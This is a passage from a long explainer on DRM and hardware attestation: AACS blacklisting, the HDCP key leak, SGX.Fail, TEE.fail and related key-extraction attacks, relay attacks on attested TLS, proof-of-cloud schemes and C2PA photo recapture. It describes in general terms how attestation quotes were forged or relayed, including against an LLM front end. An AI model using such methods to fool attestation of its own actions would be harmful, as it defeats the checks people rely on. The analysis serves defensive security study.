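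Blacklisting a key could make matters worse. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Game Theory of Blacklisting* (2007) describes an attacker who has extracted one player's device keys, keeps them secret, and publishes only the title keys of a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the device keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them and may publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every disc already sold. If it does nothing, the attacker will keep publishing some title keys, but the other films will stay protected. The authority may therefore hold back, and an attacker who realises this can publish title keys just slowly enough to avoid blacklisting.

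A reader of the post objected that studios earn most of a film's revenue in the first days and weeks, so they would protect new discs and write off the old ones. That seems right for films, but the dilemma would be harder for anyone guarding a secret that keeps its value.

### The HDCP master key

Studios also had to protect films on the cable to the television, after the player had decrypted them. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which an Intel subsidiary licenses, encrypts the picture on the cable and lets the device at each end check that the other has a licence, according to Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. This check is like remote attestation but simpler, since it shows that a television holds a licensed key but not what software the television is running.

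The licensing authority uses a master key to make the keys for individual devices. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that someone who collected the keys of a few dozen suitable devices could work out the master key. In September 2010, somebody posted the master key online. In *The master key*, a 2024 conference talk, segher and Wanda said that they had derived it from public sources and fairly cheap hardware, and had made money in the process. If so, an insider didn't need to leak it.

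Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that the leaked HDCP master key would let unlicensed manufacturers build equipment to play and copy Blu-ray discs. A stolen AACS key belongs to a particular player or model, so the authority can blacklist it. With the HDCP master key, anyone can make new device keys that every HDCP device will accept, and a forger whose key is blacklisted can make another. In remote attestation, the chip maker's root key has comparable power. But attestation normally uses ordinary digital signatures, which don't let anyone calculate a root key from the device keys below it.

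The practical damage from the leak was uncertain. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a press report that expected less piracy than after the break of CSS, because software could copy DVDs but defeating HDCP required custom hardware. A reader disagreed, suggesting that a computer with more processing power than most people had might be enough.

The replacement, HDCP version 2, uses standard encryption, but a new standard does nothing for the equipment people already own. Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) said that the leak had effectively killed the first version, but that readers' televisions were probably still using it.

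### The licensing server that could not recognise an imitation

Ultra HD Blu-ray, launched in 2015, used a new version of AACS called AACS 2. The AACS authority kept its design secret and made manufacturers sign strict non-disclosure agreements. It also demanded stronger protection for PCs, because attackers had taken the first AACS keys from a player program on an ordinary PC, where the owner controls everything in memory. Batori explains that watching a disc on a PC required Windows 10, CyberLink's PowerDVD program, and one of four generations of Intel processor with SGX.

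PowerDVD decrypts discs inside an enclave, which is SGX's name for the isolated part of a program. The enclave first has to obtain AACS 2 keys, and it does so through remote attestation:

1. The enclave requests a quote, and the machine signs it with its attestation key.
2. Intel's attestation service checks the quote and reports whether the machine has the latest security updates.
3. A licensing server decides whether that report is good enough. If it is, the server sends AACS 2 keys to the enclave.
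4. The enclave uses the keys to decrypt discs, out of the owner's sight.

This is close to the music shop that Back described in 2003. SGX.Fail, published by ten researchers in 2022, examined how it had worked in practice. The researchers ran PowerDVD on a machine with an older Intel Core i7 processor. The processor had a publicly known flaw, Foreshadow, and the machine lacked the update that dealt with it.

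According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers extracted an SGX machine's attestation keys, which let them sign attestation reports themselves. They then ran CyberLink's code outside SGX, where they could study all of it, and contacted the licensing server. The server accepted their imitation as a real player and sent it the AACS 2 keys.

The encryption and the signatures worked as designed. If somebody attacked the invoice system in the same way, they would have a key stolen from genuine hardware, along with its genuine certificate, so the signature would trace back to the hardware maker. The measurement would match because the attacker had written in the expected value, and the nonce would be fresh. The owner of Sokolov's emulated chip could also have reported any measurement, but a careful verifier would have rejected that chip because no manufacturer had certified its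 key.

With the AACS 2 keys, anyone could play Ultra HD discs without SGX. Batori, who belonged to the group, showed a disc playing on an unofficial platform at the 2023 conference, in the first public demonstration of its kind. The talk's summary describes breaking SGX as easy and cheap, and the SGX.Fail site adds that its flaws don't take a sophisticated laboratory to exploit. (In 2025, several members of the group, working with others, took attestation keys from modern servers, for which they needed physical access.)

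### Why the server accepted an unpatched machine

Intel's service had labelled the researchers' machine out of date, so the licensing server could have refused it, but CyberLink had chosen to accept such machines.

Fixing a flaw like Foreshadow requires new microcode, the low-level code that governs how a processor carries out instructions. Intel writes the microcode, but it reaches most PCs inside an update to the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. The maker of the PC or its motherboard has to prepare that update, and the owner has to install it by hand. In the group's *SGX.Fail* presentation slides, Genkin and Garman call this a complicated process that requires experienced users. They add that manufacturers are slow for fear that a faulty update will stop customers' computers from working at all.

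The group measured the delay for six SGX flaws, using updates from six motherboard makers. According to the slides, the updates came 37 to 329 days after a flaw became public. According to the project's website, the usual delay was almost two months, but some products had a fix before the flaw was public, while others waited several months or never got one. The range in the slides therefore cannot cover every product. It also includes only the time until an update existed, so the machines stayed vulnerable for longer.

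The SGX requirement already ruled out many PCs, and refusing unpatched machines would have lost CyberLink more paying customers, some of whom had no update to install, whereas a leak of AACS 2 keys would mainly hurt the studios. The group told CyberLink about its findings before publication but expected the company to go on accepting unpatched machines, which would leave PowerDVD open to nearly all known attacks on SGX. The AACS authority had a similar reason for its ninety-day notice, because cutting off a compromised key also cuts off honest people with the same equipment.

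### One master key on every machine

The group found a related weakness in Secret Network, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together). Secret Network launched in 2020, and its currency was worth more than $100 million in total when Genkin and Garman described it. Most blockchains are public, but Secret Network encrypts its users' transactions so that only SGX enclaves can read them. Every node holds the same master secret in its enclave, and a new node receives the secret after passing attestation.

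On 9 August 2022, another flaw in Intel's processors became public. The SGX.Fail group bought an inexpensive, widely available PC with that flaw and joined the network for a fee of less than one dollar. They then extracted the master secret, which would have let them decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Users' funds were generally safe, because the secret could not be used to alter the ledger. The researchers signed a message to prove that they had held the main network's keys, and then disposed of the keys.

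This is a pure case of "break once, break everywhere", and it resulted from giving every node the same secret. Biddle and colleagues had noticed the same danger in satellite television, where a company's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key. Satellite companies reduced the danger by changing the keys every few seconds. Secret Network had no way to change its master secret, and its developers began to build one only after the disclosure.

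PowerDVD's makers had ignored a warning from Intel, but Secret Network never received one. Two months after the flaw became public, Intel's service still reported affected machines as trustworthy. Intel had known about the flaw since December 2021, but planned to keep vouching for unpatched machines until 7 March 2023 to give owners time to update. After the researchers got in touch, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but only to January for popular servers and desktops.

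Genkin and Garman partly blame Intel's use of a single service for customers with conflicting needs. One list of trusted machines cannot suit both film players, whose users need months to install an update, and networks that guard private data, which must shut out vulnerable machines at once.

Secret Network's developers reacted within three days of hearing from the researchers, blocking all new nodes on 4 October. A month later they began to readmit processors without the flaw. They estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the block were potentially vulnerable, but that estimate comes from registration records and would miss an attacker who had avoided appearing in them. Anyone who had obtained an encrypted copy of the secret in time could also finish the attack later, because the remaining steps needed no contact with the network. SGX.Fail warned that nobody can know for certain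 whether someone had already done so.

Secret Network's documentation had stated that users would lose their privacy if SGX were broken, but described such a break as theoretical or as something that required a laboratory. The researchers recommended continuing to use SGX alongside other defences to make attacks harder, and planning in advance for the next flaw.

### Protection as delay

A seller can accept that somebody will break the protection eventually and still profit from it, if the break comes late enough. Princeton CITP's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* puts this idea into a simple model. It starts from the extra revenue that a studio would earn on a disc if nobody could ever copy it. Most of that revenue comes soon after release, and the rest dwindles at a rate set by L, the disc's commercial lifetime. An attacker breaks a new player every C days on average and uses it to release films,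 after which the authority blacklists the player. If both sides play as well as they can, the studio keeps roughly this share of the extra revenue:

C / (C + L)

The studio keeps half if the two times are equal. Princeton CITP had no good data on either, but guessed that attackers would need weeks to break each player (C) and that discs would sell for months (L). If C were four weeks and L six months, for example, the studio would keep about 13%. One reader looked at the sales charts and thought L was more like two or three weeks. If L were three weeks and C still four, the studio would keep 57%.

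Another reader pointed out that if C is zero, the formula leaves the studio with nothing, yet the studios still valued CSS years after its collapse. The reader's explanation was that even a broken scheme discourages some copying, because most people won't bother to hunt for keys and unofficial players. The model also assumes that protection brings in more money than it drives away, but protection can block legitimate use. Princeton CITP's writers could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS rejected the video cards.

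By this measure, AACS 2 did much better than its predecessor. About seven years passed between the launch of Ultra HD Blu-ray and the SGX.Fail results, far longer than most discs sell in quantity. That doesn't prove that films stayed off the darknet for seven years, since somebody could have broken the scheme in private, obtained a film before the studio encrypted it or recorded it from a screen. Secret Network gained much less from delay, because its users may want a payment to stay private for decades and a single break exposed past payments as well as future ones.

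Denuvo, an Irdeto product, makes PC games hard to alter, so pirates struggle to remove their copy protection. The economist William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. His study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, appeared in the journal *Entertainment Computing*.

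Pirates cracked some of these games almost immediately and others much later. Volckmann looked for features that would predict which, such as price, genre and popularity, and found none. The timing therefore seemed close to random, which made it possible to compare games cracked early with similar ones that held out. WN Hub reported the results:

| When pirates cracked the game | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
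| In the week of release | About 20% |
| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Almost none |

In the Princeton model, a fall from 20% to 5% in about six weeks means an L of roughly four weeks. Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, because many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. TechSpot noted that large publishers such as Ubisoft and EA already remove it some months after release. The percentages are approximate because Volckmann had no sales data and estimated revenue from user reviews and player numbers, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

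All of these games came out before 2023, and Denuvo now delays piracy much less. Around the end of 2025, pirates developed a new type of bypass that leaves Denuvo in the game but makes it ineffective. They got past Denuvo in major releases of early 2026, such as *Resident Evil Requiem*, within hours, according to TechSpot. HotHardware reported that every single-player game Denuvo had protected could now be cracked or bypassed, except virtual-reality titles. If L is four weeks and C is a few hours, the publisher gains almost nothing under the formula.

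But people who use the bypass have to turn off some of Windows' security features and give a pirate's software deep access to their computer. Some refuse and wait for a conventional crack, which removes Denuvo from the game and still takes skilled people a long time to make. Denuvo may therefore still delay the more cautious pirates. Irdeto has promised a countermeasure, and one game with an apparently stronger version of Denuvo stayed protected for a few days instead of a few hours.

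On 14 September 2026, Denuvo also went to federal court in California to sue voices38, an anonymous person or group that makes conventional cracks. The complaint lists 26 games, and Denuvo wants damages under the DMCA and an order against cracking any future game, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Voices38 replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal".

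The lawsuit seems to have had more effect on people it did not name than on voices38. Two weeks later, the group behind the new bypasses reportedly disbanded after a member cited the legal risk (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026). By 28 November, Denuvo's requests for information had not revealed voices38's identity, and the company was preparing to ask cryptocurrency services, internet providers and a forum (Sobiraj, *Denuvo versus voices38*, 2026).

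## Attestation keys taken from servers, and proof of where a machine is

CyberLink could have kept its film keys from the SGX.Fail group by refusing out-of-date machines. That precaution stopped being enough in 2025, when researchers took attestation keys from servers that Intel rated fully up to date. A verifier that checked for updates would still have accepted attestations forged with those keys.

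A quote can pass every check and still mislead in two ways. If the key has been stolen, anyone who has it can sign any measurement they like. In a relay, the quote is genuine but comes from a different machine than the one the relying party is dealing with.

### Keys from fully updated servers

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail worked with DDR5, so it affected the newest TEEs from Intel and AMD. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a separate team developed Battering RAM.

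The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The attack gave the researchers a key for forging SGX quotes. They used a forged quote to join a test version of Secret Network and received the secret its nodes share. The SGX.Fail group had extracted the master secret of Secret Network itself in 2022. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Battering RAM also extracted secrets from protected memory.

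In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the key that underlies both SGX and TDX attestation from Intel servers with the best available rating, "UpToDate". They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on a machine with no protection. They spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the equipment cost for this type of attack at around $170,000, and they consider the attack within reach of hobbyists. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the owner already has. It takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual essay, and three minutes according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

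Chuang and colleagues also attacked two applications that rely on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX virtual machines. One was a front end for a language model. They ran both applications without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need a key from an NVIDIA chip, because forging the TDX attestation let them present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. The loss of one manufacturer's key was therefore enough to defeat the attestation of the whole AI system.

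AMD's processors did somewhat better against TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's signing keys from a protected virtual machine, but they did not report taking AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where such physical attacks can reach them. Losing a program's own keys is still serious for an agent, which might hold bank account credentials.

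In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reported an attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, and used it to forge reports for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged one of the two flaws involved. The attack used only software, so guarding the data centre would not have prevented it.

### What the chip makers exclude

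Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice of 28 October, said the research did not change the company's view that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, said AMD planned no mitigations because it also considered such attacks out of scope.

According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel and AMD encrypt memory to defeat passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips offline, but exclude active tampering with a running machine from the attacks they aim to stop.

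Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can fix the weakness, because it lies in the hardware that encrypts memory. The earlier SGX for PCs had stronger encryption and resisted this class of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to raise the limit to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai. In September 2026, Sakurai concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026".

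AMD has made one smaller change in response to an earlier attack called BadRAM. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from August, reports that AMD's current firmware checks the memory for one type of tampering when the machine starts, and that attestation reports show whether the check was completed. The primer still lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM among the attacks SEV-SNP does not protect against, and states that the design relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack it.

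Schneier rejects the exclusion of physical access, which he calls "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that TEEs are mainly useful for protecting against malicious code on the same machine and proving what software is running. He added that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer from every physical threat.

Stubbs is right about a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, and attesting an agent's actions often has the same purpose. A contractor, for example, attests its server because the government won't simply take its word. If the server is on the contractor's own premises, the chip makers' exclusion applies to attacks by the contractor, the party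 the attestation was meant to check.

Chip makers' threat models differ on physical attacks. NVIDIA's includes administrators with physical access, but its GPUs depend on a processor from Intel or AMD, which both exclude active physical attacks from their threat models.

Blockchain networks had to respond quickly because many of them let anyone with a valid quote run a node. The WireTap paper advised them to require permission as well as a valid quote. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

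### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A relay attack doesn't require a stolen attestation key. Bryan Parno described one against TPMs in the 2008 paper "Bootstrapping Trust in a 'Trusted' Platform". Malicious software on a user's computer could forward the user's challenge to a different computer, whose genuine TPM would answer it. The user would see a valid signature and conclude that the infected computer was clean.

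A nonce does not prevent this, because the other machine signs the nonce as soon as it arrives. The measurement is also correct, since the approved program is running there.

The harm depends on what the quote covers. If the invoice agent produces a quote for every decision, containing a hash of the input and output, an impostor in the middle can only pass on decisions that the approved agent made. If the agent instead attests only once, when the connection opens, and the payment system then accepts whatever arrives over that connection, an impostor who controls it could send approvals that no agent gave and read the invoices.

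Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and each connection begins with a handshake in which the two ends agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds a quote tied to the particular connection. In 2026, participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force argued over whether the quote should come during the handshake or just after it.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue that attestation should come after the handshake, not during it. They examined seven ways of tying an early quote to its connection, for example by including the client's nonce, the server's public key or both. Using ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol, they concluded that all seven were insecure because an attacker could get the client to accept a quote from a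 different machine. None tied the quote firmly enough to the keys that encrypt the application's data.

The finding entered the public catalogue of software flaws in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, the same score as Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in TLS software. In July, a competing draft standard was withdrawn. In September, a vendor called Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues considered products from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable then. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but a computer security conference accepted the underlying analysis after peer review. Privasys, Edgeless Systems and a third vendor, Cocos AI, have also published warnings about their own software.

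The remaining disagreement is about how likely the attack is. The attacker needs a short-lived TLS key that should never leave the TEE. Sakurai argues that in a well-designed system such a key could leak only through a physical attack, so proof that the machine is in a guarded building would also address relay attacks. But this argument doesn't cover bugs in the protected program or undiscovered flaws. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can also leak through defective software or because a machine generated them from poor random numbers. They point to a flaw in some AMD processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although they don't claim that this has compromised any attested TLS product.

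Attesting after the handshake removes the need for Sakurai's assumption, which is a lot to rely on. Sakurai also expects that approach to prevent relay. Some of the people who wrote the withdrawn draft now propose one attestation quote during the handshake and more afterwards. Sardar and colleagues answer that the later quotes may stop relay, but that the early one then adds complexity for no benefit.

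They also discuss connections between AI agents and advise treating a successful attestation as one input among several. The relying party still needs to know what the agent may do, who is responsible for it and whether anyone can intervene.

### Why a quote does not show where the machine is

A quote that belongs to the right connection can still come from a machine in someone's home. The Ritual essay gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines start from, and no Google signature ties the hardware to Google's buildings. Anyone with a suitable Intel server can therefore run the firmware at home and get a TDX attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

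Rezabek and colleagues reject locating a machine by timing its replies, because network delays are too irregular, or by GPS, because it needs extra hardware. Newer proposals rely on an organisation that knows where the machine is and will sign a statement about it. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this Proof of Cloud, meaning cryptographic proof that a protected program runs on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure. They compare Intel's version with one from Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain and employs both researchers.

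### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. It works as follows:

1. When the provider installs a machine, the machine generates an identifier called a Platform Instance Identity, or PIID.
2. The provider collects the PIIDs of its machines. For each one, it signs an endorsement that contains the PIID, the owner's name and the dates between which the endorsement is valid.
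3. When the machine attests, its PIID accompanies the quote, in evidence that leads back to Intel.
4. The verifier checks the quote as usual. It then checks the signature and dates on the endorsement, and compares the two PIIDs.
5. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name to the relying party, which decides whether that owner is good enough.

This also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Sakurai explains, for a similar scheme, that the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the machine it came from. Someone who extracts a key from a server at home can forge measurements but not the server's identity. No trusted provider has endorsed that server, so the forger would need a key from inside a provider's data centre.

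*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by three Intel employees (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), gives the details but leaves several decisions to the parties. The relying party has to find out for itself whose signatures to trust. The organisation that signs an endorsement need not be the owner named in it, so a relying party that wants them to be the same must check.

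The draft includes no way to revoke a single endorsement, so a mistaken or outdated one normally stays valid until it expires. The provider can revoke the certificate it signed with, but that cancels every other endorsement signed under the same certificate. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend short validity periods, although Intel's own tool defaults to five years. With that default, a mistaken endorsement could stay valid for much longer than the ninety days' notice the AACS authority had to give before it blacklisted a player's leaked keys.

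The tools are also new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an undated notice by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the generator, which could extract identifiers from machines. By September 2026, Sakurai was describing Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) as part of Intel's standard attestation software. POE covers only Intel's SGX and TDX.

### Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance

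POE identifies a machine's owner but doesn't cover the software running beneath the protected virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to cover both. DCEA uses a second source of evidence, a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, and ties the TPM's quote to the TEE's.

In the more demanding version, a customer rents a whole physical server and installs its own software, which nobody else has reason to trust. The server has a physical TPM. The customer's software also runs a virtual TPM, a program that does the same job for the protected virtual machine. The procedure has five steps:

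1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the underlying software, including the virtual TPM, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM can sign those results with a key that leads back to the provider's certificate, which shows whose machine it is.
3. The virtual TPM creates its own signing key and seals it to the recorded measurements. If somebody changes the underlying software, the key stops working.
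4. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its TDX quote, and the physical TPM signs a statement about the same key.
5. The verifier checks the nonce, the quotes and the certificates. It also checks that the hash matches and that the measurements common to both quotes agree.

The main threat here is a form of relay, in which an operator could run the virtual machine on its own premises and forward the TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. Checking measurements alone would not reveal this, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The verifier relies on the hash and the provider's certificate to link the evidence to one machine.

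Rezabek and colleagues proved mathematically that this link holds, and built a prototype on Google's cloud. Their proof assumes an attacker who controls all the server's software but cannot tamper with its hardware or forge the hardware's signatures, so it does not cover a server whose attestation key has been stolen.

The simpler version is for ordinary rented virtual machines, where the provider runs the virtual TPM and also issues its certificate. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version is weaker because it depends on the provider's honesty. They think trusting the provider is economically reasonable, since a provider that tampered with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

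DCEA takes more work to set up than POE, and it is slower. Sakurai cites the DCEA researchers' figures of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. That delay hardly matters for a monthly invoice. Sakurai's more important objection is that a TPM can have flaws of its own, so relying on one gives attackers another target.

### Other ways to vouch for a machine

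Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, resembles POE but works with Intel, AMD and Arm chips. Any organisation can sign certificates for its own machines and publish a list of those it has revoked. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of machines and their locations.

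| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| POE | The owner, or someone acting for it | No way to revoke a single endorsement |
| DCEA | The cloud provider, through the TPM's certificate | More complex, and relies on a TPM |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members who verify each machine | Slow and costly to add machines |

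Some cloud providers already supply proof that a machine is theirs. According to the Ritual essay, Amazon signs the attestations from its Nitro system, so a valid one shows that the machine is Amazon's. Proof-of-Guardrail, the system for proving that a safety filter ran, used Nitro, so it had this assurance. But Nitro does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do, and it does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft also supplies a certificate that identifies its cloud. When the essay appeared, Google's cloud had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though work on one was reportedly under way.

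### Machines that move and owners who vouch for themselves

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach identify a weakness that POE and DCEA share. Each shows that a machine was in a provider's inventory at a particular time, but relies on the provider to keep that inventory accurate. A dishonest data centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building. The machine would still have its PIID and could keep producing valid proofs from an uncontrolled location until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records.

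A factory reset gives a machine a new PIID, so old endorsements no longer match it. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset whenever a machine changes hands. That works for an honest sale, but someone who removed a machine to misuse it would have no reason to reset it.

The provider may not know exactly what happens to its machines either. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that one firm may make the hardware, another run the building and a third maintain the software. They suggest that the long-term answer is hardware whose design outsiders can inspect and whose keys come from tiny physical variations in each chip. The Ritual essay describes such research as years from production.

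Until then, location proofs are probably most useful where the provider has little to gain from cheating. According to the essay, physical attackers in a large data centre would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, and the attack would involve several people who might talk. An insider who can alter software, or a secret legal order to the provider, would leave fewer traces. In the invoice agent's case, a large cloud provider would have little motive to help a customer forge a $4,800 approval.

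A contractor that runs its own data centre, however, could sign a valid endorsement for its own servers, and the government would learn only that the machines belong to the contractor. To learn more, the government would have to require an independent host or send someone to inspect the machines.

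## The analog hole and signed photographs of screens

Anyone in the room can copy a film playing on a television by pointing a camera at the screen, without a stolen key or a relayed quote. The player has already decrypted the film and sent it to the licensed screen. The recording has no copy protection because the camera receives only light.

The analog hole is the possibility of re-recording a protected work once a device has shown or played it to a person. The name refers to the last step of playback, which turns digital data into analog light and sound. Every scheme that protects works made for people has this hole, because a work is worthless to buyers who can't see or hear it, and cameras and microphones can record what people see and hear.

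Encryption, protected hardware and attestation all act before the screen shows the picture. Even if nobody had broken SGX, PowerDVD would still have sent its picture to a screen that somebody could film. The AACS authority's blacklist would not have helped either, because filming the screen takes no key from the player, which is working as its maker intended.

Programs and games are much less exposed to the analog hole than films are, because people use them interactively. Filming someone playing a game doesn't produce a copy that others can play. A vendor can also keep part of a program in the cloud, whereas a streaming service has to send each viewer the whole film.

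A re-recording is often worse than the original, but software can capture streamed music from the output of a computer's sound card with no loss that a listener would notice. Any loss also happens only once, because the new recording is an ordinary digital file that people can copy perfectly. One good re-recording can therefore supply the whole darknet.

### Attempts to close the hole

Film studios and their suppliers first tried to interfere with recording equipment. A system called Macrovision distorted the video signal sent to the television. This disrupted the circuit that video recorders used to control brightness, so the picture on a copy became lighter and darker at random. The distortion sometimes spoiled the original picture too, and people could buy devices that counteracted it.

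In 2002 and 2003, the US film industry publicly discussed laws to close the analog hole. These would probably have required recording devices to check every incoming signal for a watermark, a hidden mark in the picture or sound, and restrict the recording if they found one. Inventors of watermarks were particularly interested, because every manufacturer would presumably have needed a licence for their patents. One bill from that period, the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, never became law. The industry could get some of the same restrictions by contract, because manufacturers had to accept a DRM scheme's conditions to license it.

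Studios also restricted the analog outputs on players. A Blu-ray or HD DVD disc could signal a player to lower the resolution of these outputs, a broadcaster could switch them off on a set-top box, and some later players have none.

None of these measures stopped people from filming a screen with a camcorder. In 2009, the Motion Picture Association of America itself recommended that teachers do this instead of circumventing a DVD's encryption. The association evidently considered a poorer copy the lesser evil. Overall, the measures did little more than make many copies worse or less convenient to produce.

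### From leaks at the output to deception at the input

A camera that signs its photographs has the opposite weakness. It signs each picture with a stored private key as it takes it, so that viewers can tell a photograph from a computer-generated image. The camera can protect a picture from the moment light enters the lens, but it can't control what is in front of the lens. Someone can display a fake picture on a good television, photograph the screen, and get a genuine signature on the result, as if the scene were real. This is called recapture, and it can also be done by photographing a print or by filming either one.

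| | Protected film | Signed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the protection | To prevent copying | To show where a picture came from |
| Where the protection ends | At the screen | At the lens |
| What somebody does there | Films the screen | Photographs a screen |
| What they get | A real work without its protection | A false scene with a genuine signature |

With both the analog hole and signed photographs of screens, the likely attacker is the device's owner, and the hardware works as designed. But one re-recorded film can serve a million people, whereas each false photograph must be made separately. Photographing screens is therefore a poor way to flood social media with fakes, though a forger who wants to discredit a politician may need only one.

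Camera makers also have more options for a remedy than film studios do. A studio wants its audience to see the film clearly, and a camera can record whatever the audience can see clearly. A camera maker can add sensors that measure something about the scene besides its appearance, so that a forger has to fool those sensors as well.

### What Content Credentials assert

Most signing cameras follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. The standard defines Content Credentials, signed records of a file's history that normally travel inside the file. Each record has three components, as C2PA (2025) explains:

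- Assertions are statements about the file. Two are compulsory: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash or similar cryptographic link to the file's contents.
- The claim ties the assertions together.
- The signature covers the claim. The certificate for the signing key should lead back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

A checker tests whether the record is well-formed, valid and trusted. A record is well-formed if the software can read it without errors. It is valid if the signature matches and the certificate is in date and has not been revoked. It is trusted if it is valid and the certificate leads to an authority the checker recognises.

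The hash in a photograph's record does the same job as output binding in an agent's quote. The record has no nonce, because someone who looks at the photograph five years later can't supply one when it is taken. C2PA relies instead on time stamps, in which an outside authority certifies that the signed file existed at a certain moment. An offline camera can't contact that authority, so the standard allows somebody to add the time stamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

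Content Credentials only let a checker establish that the provenance record is intact, belongs to the file and comes from a signer on a known list. C2PA's 2025 explanation acknowledges that they do not show whether the provenance data is "true". A checker can also learn little from a missing record, because anyone can strip the whole record from a file, and social media sites often do so unintentionally.

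C2PA's security guidance for the standard describes a case of recapture in which somebody photographs an image on a high-definition television. The result is "technically valid and realistic", but a viewer who lacks the context assumes that it shows a real event. The guidance lists this among attacks on "human assumptions" rather than "technical attacks". That seems fair, since the camera correctly signed the light that came through its lens. But the signature is not much use to a newspaper editor, who mainly wants to know whether the event happened.

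Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, reached a similar view in its own study. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, write that valid provenance data does not prove the content true, and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. They found general confusion about the purpose and limits of such methods, and they worry about people relying on them too much. (One of the report's contributors, Paul England, had also co-written the darknet paper in 2002.)

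heise online's *Photo news* defends the standard against the complaint that a photograph of a monitor is enough to undermine it, pointing out that the signed record can also include who took the picture, where and when. If an unknown person in a small town photographs the US president on a monitor and publishes the picture, few people will believe it. A well-known agency photographer's picture from outside the White House is credible even without a signature, and a signature makes it more credible.

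This argument works well for news agencies, which can use signatures to stop others from passing off fakes as their work. But an agency's readers are mostly trusting the photographer, so a signature adds less when the only picture of an event comes from a stranger, which is often when people most want proof.
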